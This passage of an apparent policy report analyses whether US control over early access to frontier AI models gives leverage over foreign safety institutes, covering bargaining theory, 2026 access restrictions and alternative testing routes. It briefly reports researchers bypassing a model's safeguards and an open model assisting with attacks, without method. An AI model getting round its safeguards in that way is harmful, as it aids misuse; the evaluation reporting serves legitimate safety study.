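Withholding access can also hurt the United States by depriving it of useful findings. If a Korean institute discovers that a model will explain how to make a poison when asked in Korean, the lab can fix the fault for everyone. Without the test, the fault remains, and someone in the United States can exploit it with a translation app. But a partner that would publish the finding anyway can weaken its own bargaining position, because American officials can wait and read it without offering anything in return.

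These costs determine whether a threat is worth making. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the earlier theory to cases in which the parties can threaten each other, so that the threats set the fallbacks. Suppose that American officials threaten to reduce the partner's fallback from 2 to 0, and that doing so would reduce the US fallback from 6 to 5. With a total of 10 to divide, the United States would get 7.5 and the partner 2.5. If carrying out the threat would reduce the US fallback to 4, the shares would stay at 7 and 3, and if it would reduce the fallback further, the threat would shrink the US share. So a threat helps the United States only if carrying it out would hurt the partner more than it hurts the United States.

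The partner must also consider whether the United States would carry out its threat. Once the partner had refused, American officials would get 5 by carrying it out or 6 by quietly dropping it, so a partner that knew this should refuse. Muthoo imagines a corrupt policeman who catches a thief with a million dollars and demands a bribe. However terrible the punishment, the policeman can't get more than half the money by threatening to report the thief, because reporting would bring the policeman nothing. Likewise, a partner's heavy dependence does not by itself make an American threat believable.

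Officials can make a threat more believable by making it harder to back down. For example, a president who has announced that no foreign government will see American models first would be embarrassed to give way. The United States also deals with many other countries, and might accept a loss with one to convince the rest that its threats are serious. Partners can also commit themselves publicly, for instance by promising their voters never to trade away a safety rule, but if both sides do this they may end up with no deal.

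Time may also favour the United States. Muthoo explains that the more patient side usually gets the larger share. An institute that wants to test a model before its 1 March launch is in a hurry in February, while American officials who already have the model are not. Leicht argues that countries should negotiate early because their terms will get worse as AI becomes more important.

But a threat gives its targets a reason to look for substitutes. Farrell and Newman describe how, before the First World War, Germany responded to British control of undersea telegraph cables by trying to develop wireless. In the 1970s, other banks in Europe and America built SWIFT partly because they feared having to rely on a messaging system promoted by an American bank, later called Citibank.

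In the example, a partner that responded to a threat by raising its fallback from 2 to 4 would cut the American share from 7 to 6 in every later negotiation, which outweighs the one-time gain of 0.5 from the threat. However, substitutes take time to build, and a threat can be effective for as long as the partner has no alternative. SWIFT, for example, was founded in 1973 and sent its first message in 1977. Leicht also thinks it is risky to rely on open-weight models, partly because governments may stop developers from publishing the most capable ones.

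### Five questions for a negotiator

1. What does the United States want in return for access? The answer should be a specific request from someone who can influence access. It is probably wrong if it consists of quotations from speeches, or if nobody can say what would happen the day after the partner agreed.

2. What would the partner lose without early access that it could not recover after the model's release? Be suspicious if the estimate includes everything the country does with American AI, or if the testers cannot name a decision that early results changed.

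3. What would a refusal cost the United States and the lab? "Nothing" is a doubtful answer if either has acted on the partner's findings before. "A great deal" is just as doubtful if the only people who say so are technical staff who have no part in the decision.

4. Who would carry out the threat or keep the promise, and why would they? An answer that names "Washington" and not an office is too vague. Another bad sign is that it takes the lab's obedience for granted.

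5. How good is each side's fallback now, and how good will it be in a year? The partner's estimate is wrong if it relies on a model its testers have never run or on money its government has not approved. The estimate for the United States is wrong if it ignores what American testers could learn from the partner and then do for themselves.

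## What the access restrictions of 2026 showed

Between June and October 2026, the US government repeatedly limited who could use or test American frontier models. These restrictions are the best available test of whether controlling access gives the US leverage. If it does, there should be at least one case in which American officials asked another government for something and that government agreed in order to regain access.

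### Anthropic takes Mythos abroad

Until June, the labs chose their own foreign partners. Anthropic's Mythos model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company did not offer it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations that could use it to repair their own systems. In early June, Anthropic extended access to institutions in some fifteen countries. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that the expansion covered more than 150 organisations.

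Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, recalls that the model led to crisis meetings of finance ministers and central bankers, who feared that someone would use it to attack the financial system. But there is no sign that any country made a policy concession to get access to it.

American officials objected to at least one recipient of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), they were concerned that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, and reportedly had a South Korean telecoms provider in mind.

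### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to the Treasury secretary, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). About a day of hurried exchanges followed.

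At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

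That evening, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It also said that AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. As Anthropic described the order, British officials lost access to the model along with all other foreigners.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the two sides' disagreement over how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the bypass exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

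The company nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the company's account is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the order.

The US government restored access in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide on 1 July. Even after the licence requirement ended, Anthropic could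 not immediately choose foreign partners for Mythos 5 on its own. It wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to its international partners.

Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments. The United States therefore did trade access for commitments in June, but with an American company. None of the accounts mentions a foreign government taking part in the talks.

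### Does export law cover a hosted model?

According to Rozenshtein, the June order was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on a single company without public consultation.

Export controls normally apply to things that leave the country. When someone in Nairobi asks Fable 5 a question, the model runs on Anthropic's servers and only the answer leaves the country. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

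The rules also cover "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that answering someone's questions releases the model to them. The user never sees the weights or the code. The Commerce Department has said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also cited a provision about military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, even though the ban also covered Canadians.

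The government has two possible replies. The first is that access can amount to a transfer, because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, but the rules do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export.

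The other reply, which Rozenshtein discusses, is that some of a model's answers may be controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. This could justify controls on those answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block them. Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible. But he notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use from abroad, which would hardly have been necessary if existing law clearly covered such use.

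Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, but Rasser still described the question as unsettled in late July.

The legal doubt gives a foreign negotiator limited protection against a sudden cut-off. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied within hours, as most companies facing criminal penalties would. The doubt helps more against a long cut-off, because a court would have time to end it. It offers the least protection to an institute that wants the weights themselves, since Rozenshtein thinks they are the clearest fit for export controls.

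### GPT-5.6 and Gold Eagle

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, the White House got OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 by request alone. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

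OpenAI released the model to a short list of partners on 26 June. Everyone else, American or foreign, had to wait. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later and that the limited release was "not our preferred long term model" for launches.

The officials gave security as their reason. In *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, Gold cites a source who said both OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos. The executive order of 2 June had promised a voluntary process for such cases, but OpenAI executives said the process did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

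OpenAI also knew that the administration had just used an export order against its competitor Anthropic. According to an official cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause its release. OpenAI had been working with the government on GPT-5.6 since before the order and may have agreed anyway, but any lab that received a request after 12 June had reason to wonder what would happen if it refused.

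In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities. CNBC reported that the programme would also put the White House in charge of deciding which organisations could use new models. CNBC's two sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the partner lists of Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

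A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called participation voluntary. Decisions about their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", the official said in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a lab could volunteer its list and then choose to drop anyone the officials disliked. A foreign bank dropped this way would lose access to the model just as it would under a government order.

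TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the testing framework the administration finalised in August would apply only to closed models. No report on GPT-5.6, Gold Eagle or the August framework mentions a request to a foreign government.

### The hold on British testing

Britain had the most early access to lose. In the summer, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI could test almost every frontier model before release (Sandle, Reuters).

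On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations. They are again the same model with different safeguards, and according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they have the strongest hacking abilities of any model the company had released. AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations had Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the US government to add international partners.

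Anthropic did have time for outside testing. METR, a private American evaluator, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before the release (METR, 2026). But METR was assessing whether the model could speed up AI research, so its work could not replace a British test of hacking ability. AISI could still use Fable 5.1 like anyone else, but only with the model's safeguards in place.

At about the same time, AISI tested OpenAI's new Astra model, which OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity. So the US apparently had no general ban in early September on showing dangerous models to the British. Perhaps nobody had asked OpenAI to withhold Astra, or American testers had already finished with it.

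On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) interpreted the request as including the three models launched that week. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

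*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives the American explanation, which is that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before labs shared the models with partners. A senior official told Politico that the United States should go first "because they're American companies", and added that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

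AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model. Earlier that month, the Cabinet Office had said only that AISI was still working closely with companies, including Anthropic. The labs declined to comment, but according to Politico they had not objected to the request. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) relays this and also cites President Trump's view that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

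The claim about a standing policy is hard to reconcile with the earlier tests. AISI had examined both Fable 5 and Astra around the time of their release, so if the Americans always went first, they had previously left the British enough time to run their own tests.

The sequence of events is also unclear. *Kommersant* dates the White House's request to late September and describes Anthropic's restriction of Mythos 5.1 as a response to it, but Anthropic had already released that model without AISI's involvement on 1 September. Either officials made an earlier request that went unreported at the time, or Anthropic held the model back for its own reasons. After its experience in June, it may have wanted to be careful about foreign access without waiting for instructions.

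### Why did the White House change its mind?

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its objection. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, and the actual hold may have been longer. For Mythos 5.1, at least 40 days passed between the release and the news of the reversal.

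The only published explanation is a Telegraph report that Narayan lobbied behind the scenes, as relayed by Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. Butcher's account of the report doesn't mention anything Britain gave in return. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two labs immediately commented when Reuters asked.

Britain's public position did not become more accommodating. On 12 October, the day after the news, Narayan was due to give a speech arguing that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. He also planned to announce stricter rules on reporting AI-related security breaches for companies that run critical infrastructure. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had recently promised at the United Nations to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek common international safety standards. If the White House had wanted to stop any of this, it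 dropped its pressure without succeeding.

A smaller concession would be much harder to detect. AISI might have agreed to wait until American testers had finished, to show its findings to CAISI first, or to protect unreleased models more strictly. Waiting would have given the White House what its official had asked for. No outlet has reported such a promise, but neither government would have had much reason to announce one.

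The reversal may also have had nothing to do with a British offer. American testers could have finished their reviews of the September models. The administration's attitude to safety was changing too. The Straits Times called the decision a sign of a softer stance, and noted that Trump's AI task force had said two days earlier that developers must report security incidents.

### Who conceded what

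| Episode | American action | Who lost access | Known concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos extended abroad, early June | Concern about at least one recipient | Nobody known | None |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12–30 June | Order under export law | All users | Anthropic's commitments to the US government |
| GPT-5.6, late June | Request to OpenAI | Everyone outside a short list, temporarily | OpenAI limited its launch |
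| Gold Eagle, July | Reported approval of partner lists, which the White House denies | Unknown | Labs reportedly give up the final say on partners |
| British testing, September–October | Request to OpenAI and Anthropic | AISI | None known |

The restrictions showed that the United States can deny other countries access to frontier models. It made two models unavailable worldwide in one evening, and later shut out the best-funded government testing institute with a request. However, all the known concessions came from companies. There is no public evidence that any government changed its position on safety cooperation to regain access, or that American officials asked one to. A large concession, such as abandoning a planned law, is unlikely because people would have noticed it. Small promises between officials are much harder to rule out, since they could have gone unnoticed.

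A restriction that was not meant as a bargaining move is poor evidence of how well such a move would work, and security caution explains most of the pattern. The restrictions focused on models with strong hacking abilities and began after a reported flaw in the safeguards, and the administration restored access to American institutions before foreign ones. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited a review of "diversion risks", the risk of the models ending up in the wrong hands (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed over the summer gave officials more reason to worry by September.

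Caution does not fully explain the restrictions, though. The June order locked out Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem. Keeping a model from AISI also does not obviously make American systems safer, since AISI has a record of finding vulnerabilities that labs can then repair. A White House worried about leaks might still want fewer people to have the model, even if that excludes skilled testers.

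The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic may explain why the June export order was so severe. In March, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it sought limits on how its models could be used. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, although his own argument does not depend on it. Rozenshtein wrote at the time that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models.

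But less than two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and its September request covered both companies. OpenAI did get gentler treatment, which could be because of favouritism or just because it cooperated earlier. Either way, a foreign government has reason not to depend on a single lab, because it could lose access through a quarrel it has no part in.

On the public evidence, a bargaining move against Britain is the weakest of the three readings, though Britain's negotiators may know more. The case for it rests mainly on timing. Trump and Burnham met at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before the news of the hold, while Britain was promoting international standards that the White House disliked. But AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1 three weeks before they met. The official's stated condition was that Americans test first, which Britain could not meet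 by changing its laws. The administration also relented just as Narayan was preparing to call for tougher rules.

Whatever the motives were, the restrictions have changed how a partner would judge a future American threat. It can no longer assume that the United States would hesitate to cut off an ally, or that the labs would resist. But it also knows that both of the year's best-known cut-offs ended within weeks, and that the June one drew opposition at home. More than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Google and Adobe, asked the administration to lift it. When the Chinese company Moonshot released a competitive model in July, even Sacks warned that tying up American labs was "how you lose the AI race".

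A threat to keep a model from foreign customers for a year is therefore hard to believe, and much less credible than a threat to keep it from a testing institute for a few weeks. That can be long enough for the institute to miss a launch. AISI apparently missed four models in September alone.

Before starting its own talks, a smaller partner should ask British officials whether AISI now has to wait for American testers to finish, and for how long. If it does, the United States obtained at least one concession in 2026, and other countries should expect to be offered the same terms.

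## What a partner can still test if access is refused

If American labs gave a smaller partner no early access, it could still test models after release, test open-weight models, make its own agreements with labs, or use the law. The better the testing it can do in these ways, the less it has to concede for a deal. The US government could block some of these options much more easily than others.

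### Testing after release

An institute can learn a lot about a released model by buying access to it like any other customer. Korea's AI Safety Institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026, according to *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026). It did nearly all of this before Korea made its safety agreements with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. But it published little more than a list of models and test topics, so outsiders can't judge how good the tests were.

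Language tests work particularly well without special access. The Korean telecoms company KT and its partners have built a set of 5,500 test items on the languages and cultures of ten countries, including Korea, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates (서, 2026, *KT, AI 안전성·문화적 민감성 평가 벤치마크 'XL-SafetyBench' 공개*). An institute can run items like these through an ordinary programming interface and see the same answers that local users will see, which are what it wants to test.

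Whether testing for a risk can wait until a model's release depends mostly on who controls when the harm starts. If a model garbles dosage instructions in Thai, a clinic's patients are safe until the clinic starts using it, and the health ministry can tell clinics to hold off until its testers have finished. People who ask a chatbot for medical advice at home won't wait for the ministry, but the harm in the first few weeks is probably limited, and the lab can correct the model afterwards.

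Testing for hacking risks can't wait in the same way, because a government can delay its own banks' use of a model but can't control criminals abroad. The public version's safeguards will slow them down, though perhaps not for long. Amazon's researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release. An institute that starts testing on launch day has no head start on attackers.

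Biological misuse is the worst risk to leave untested until a model is public. Very few people would try it in the model's first month, but a single success could be catastrophic, and nobody can recall a pathogen. A public account is also a poor tool for studying it, because refusals are hard to interpret and someone who asks hundreds of questions about nerve agents or viruses looks just like the users labs try to ban. There may be a partial way round this problem for hacking. An Anthropic executive told reporters in Singapore that any organisation can apply to join the company's cyber verification programme (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*), so an institute could presumably apply too.

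Washington can cut off public access to a model, as it did in June when its order led Anthropic to suspend two models for everyone. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) reports that the order prompted calls in Korea for the country to develop its own models. But suspending a model is an expensive way to stop an institute from testing it, because it also cuts off the lab's paying customers. The lab can keep an institute out at less expense by releasing its strongest model only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

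### Open-weight models

An institute that can't test a closed model can still test an open-weight model of similar ability. How useful this is depends on how long it has to wait for one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the estimated gap had been six to ten months.

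AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks that each required a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking weak encryption. They ranged from 18 for people with a technical background and little security experience to 8 for experts with ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI then found the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, so the gap was four months. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

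The other kind of test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, hence the seven-month figure. V4-Pro did worse than the headline suggests, falling short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models at hacking.

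AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these simulations. The simulations also had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and when a model got stuck, the testers couldn't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. The true gap may be slightly smaller than measured, because the testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about anything other than hacking.

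A bigger problem for a negotiator is that the study covers only past results, namely how long open models took to catch up with the closed models of late 2025 and early 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI doesn't claim that open models will repeat them on the same schedule. If they did, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November.

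In July, the best candidate, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, was still significantly behind the latest frontier models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test measured how far a model got towards a working attack on each of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged about 76% and that Kimi K3 couldn't manage the hardest levels. Kimi K3 did beat GLM-5.2, and its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks. A negotiator should ask for a more recent measurement before relying on the four-to-seven-month figure.

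The delay between a closed model and a comparable open one puts a rough limit on how much early access is worth for assessing hacking risks. Suppose a closed model could take over a typical hospital network. An institute with access learns this at once, while one without access has to wait for a comparable open model and needs to know enough about hospital networks to set up the test. If the open model arrives ten months later, the hospital has ten months less to prepare. If the delay is only four months, less time is lost and the United States can ask for less in return for access.

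The shorter gap between closed and open models also leaves defenders less time. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A country without access can't use that time properly, and its testers get the open model on the same day as attackers. Early access therefore gives a country fewer months to prepare than before, but one that needs half a year to repair its hospital networks may value each month more.

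Open weights also have some advantages over early access, because the institute can remove the safeguards and can repeat a test a year later on exactly the same model. Testing can also be cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, one run of AISI's network simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. But tests of an open model reveal very little about the particular faults of a closed one. For example, testing a Chinese model won't show whether American hospital software makes mistakes in Swahili.

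The United States cannot easily stop a partner from testing open models, because the leading ones come from Chinese companies. Those companies could remove this option for future models by keeping their best ones private.

### Agreements with the labs

The governments of Japan, Australia, South Korea and Singapore have made safety agreements with American AI companies, as the American and British governments have, and others probably have too. The terms these four have published include much less than the early access in CAISI's 2024 agreements.

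In April, for example, the Australian Government (2026) published its memorandum with Anthropic. The parties plan "technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety institutions, including Australia's own institute. They don't mention access to models, and they state that the memorandum is not intended to have legal effect. Anthropic went further in public, saying it would share findings on new capabilities and risks and take part in joint evaluations, according to GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026). A joint evaluation of a model already on sale would satisfy that promise, so Australian officials should find out which models Anthropic has in mind.

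Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025. The institute's summary, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025), describes an exchange of information and good practice on evaluating models. Japan may have early access under another arrangement, but this agreement isn't evidence of it.

Korea's agreements are more specific. Its safety institute signed one with OpenAI on 17 June 2026. *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU* (박, 2026) describes it as OpenAI's fourth with a national safety institute, after those of the United States, Britain and Japan. The two will use the institute's Korean test data to check OpenAI's models for made-up answers and safety problems. The next day, the science ministry announced an agreement with Anthropic that covers attempts to make AI agents misbehave, the risk of misuse in Korean, and rapid sharing of information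 about cyber threats, including threats to banks. Korea is offering the labs something they would struggle to produce themselves, but the published accounts don't mention it getting unreleased models in return.

Singapore signed agreements with Microsoft on 12 June (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*) and with Anthropic on 14 October. Anthropic's head of policy for the region said that Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models, even though its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a $30 billion investment round in the company in February. Singapore also ranks second among 121 countries in use of Anthropic's Claude models relative to population, Koh reports. Perhaps Singapore never asked for priority access, or Anthropic was being careful about the White House. Either way, investment and heavy use may not be enough to get a smaller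 partner early access.

Korea's agreement with Anthropic was the most exposed to American pressure, because the ministry announced it six days after the US government had barred foreigners from the company's two best models. The two sides had been discussing cooperation since February (김, 2026, *정부, 앤트로픽과 'AI 안전' 협력 체결…글로벌 AI 동맹 확대*), and the order didn't prevent the signing. But there is no sign that the agreement restored Korea's access any sooner than other countries'.

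None of the four countries' agreements seems to have broken down in 2026, perhaps because they contained so little that Washington would want to stop. The White House did interrupt AISI's arrangement, which included early access. A partner that wins early access from a lab should expect the same risk. It can probably keep exchanging information during a dispute, which is still useful. The partner could learn more about biological risk from a lab's own results on a version with reduced safeguards than from months of work with a public account, though it would have to trust the lab's reporting.

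### What the law can compel

The European Commission doesn't need a lab's agreement to evaluate its models. The Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act and has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Its main power over models, summarised on the Commission's *Article 92* page, is to evaluate one to check that its provider is obeying the Act or to investigate systemic risks. It can evaluate a model for compliance only after asking for information and finding the answers insufficient. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

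*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), adopted in July, lets the Commission demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that host it. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the lab's employees have, make the lab switch off logs that would show what the testers did, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. On paper, this is more than AISI or CAISI can insist on.

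The European Commission's power to evaluate AI models probably doesn't cover unreleased ones. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On a plain reading, the Commission has to wait until launch. It might argue that a model already released to a few European banks is on the market, but nobody has tested that argument.

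The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*), but did not change the August 2026 start of enforcement against model providers.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. These were requests for information, not access to models. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish site TIC's en la Web, reports more than thirty recipients. In October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

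The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's break-ins because it thought the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays this from Euronews, adds that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers those incidents. If the new answers are also insufficient, the office will have grounds to evaluate the models. By early December, it did not appear to have publicly demanded access to any of them.

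A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could go further and restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would hurt the European companies that use the model, so a lab might doubt that the Commission would go through with one. A demand for access would harm Europe much less and is therefore more credible.

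Washington could make it hard for American labs to obey a demand for access under the EU's AI Act. If the Commission ordered a lab to hand over weights while the Commerce Department required a licence to export them, the lab would have to break one set of rules or the other. The lab could avoid this conflict by launching later in Europe, or not at all.

AISI has no such powers, so it could neither fine Anthropic nor order access when the company left it out of testing in September. Most smaller partners are in the same position, and passing a law may not change it. Korea's AI Basic Act gives companies certain duties based on how much computing went into training a model. But 박 points out that Korea needs the companies' cooperation to check the figure, and that no model currently falls under those duties. A small country outside the EU would also find it harder to threaten a large fine, because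 the lab could leave its market.

### How much warning one country would lose

Imagine a small EU member state whose institute has lost early access to an American model due for general release on 1 March. How many months of warning does it lose if it relies on each route instead? The answer depends on some assumptions:

- Early access would have begun on 1 February, and the tests take equally long on every route.
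- An open-weight model matches the new model's hacking ability four to seven months after release, as AISI measured for earlier models.
- For biology, the same wait is six to twelve months. This is a guess, because AISI measured only hacking.
- Under a direct agreement, the lab shares its own results on launch day.
- The Commission gets access three to six months after launch and tells member states what it finds. This is also a guess, since it seems never to have used the power.

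| Route | Hacking | Biological misuse | Faults in the local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing after release | 1 month, with safeguards in place | 1 month, with safeguards in place | 1 month |
| Open-weight models | 5–8 months | 7–13 months | No substitute |
| Direct agreement | 1 month, relying on the lab's results | 1 month, relying on the lab's results | 1 month |
| EU law | 4–7 months | 4–7 months | 4–7 months |

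For language faults, the country loses a month and can recover most of it by telling hospitals and ministries to adopt the model in April instead of March. If language faults are its main concern, it should concede very little for early access.

For hacking, the institute can check the public version's safeguards after a month, but it needs at least four or five months to measure for itself what the model, or a similar one, can do without those safeguards. The loss is real but limited. For biological misuse, the institute has to rely on the lab's word or hope that the Commission acts, and both could fail. Early access is therefore worth most to the country for assessing biological misuse, and the country might reasonably concede most to get it for that purpose.

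The language column depends heavily on the first assumption. Outside testers sometimes get much less than a month, as METR did with Mythos 5.1. If early access lasted two weeks, every figure in the table would fall by about half a month, and the loss for language would almost disappear. But if the lab gave the model only to selected organisations, the country would lose the first route. A country outside the EU would lose the last route too, unless the Commission chose to share its findings.

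A hold also applies to the whole model, whichever risk prompted it. The White House has mostly held back models because they are good at hacking, but an institute shut out for that reason can't run its biological tests either. The partner could ask for a version that still refuses to help with hacking but has reduced biological safeguards. Anthropic already supplies the same model with different safeguards to different customers, so this may be technically feasible, and it would withhold the ability that worries American officials most.

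## What partners have contributed to joint tests so far

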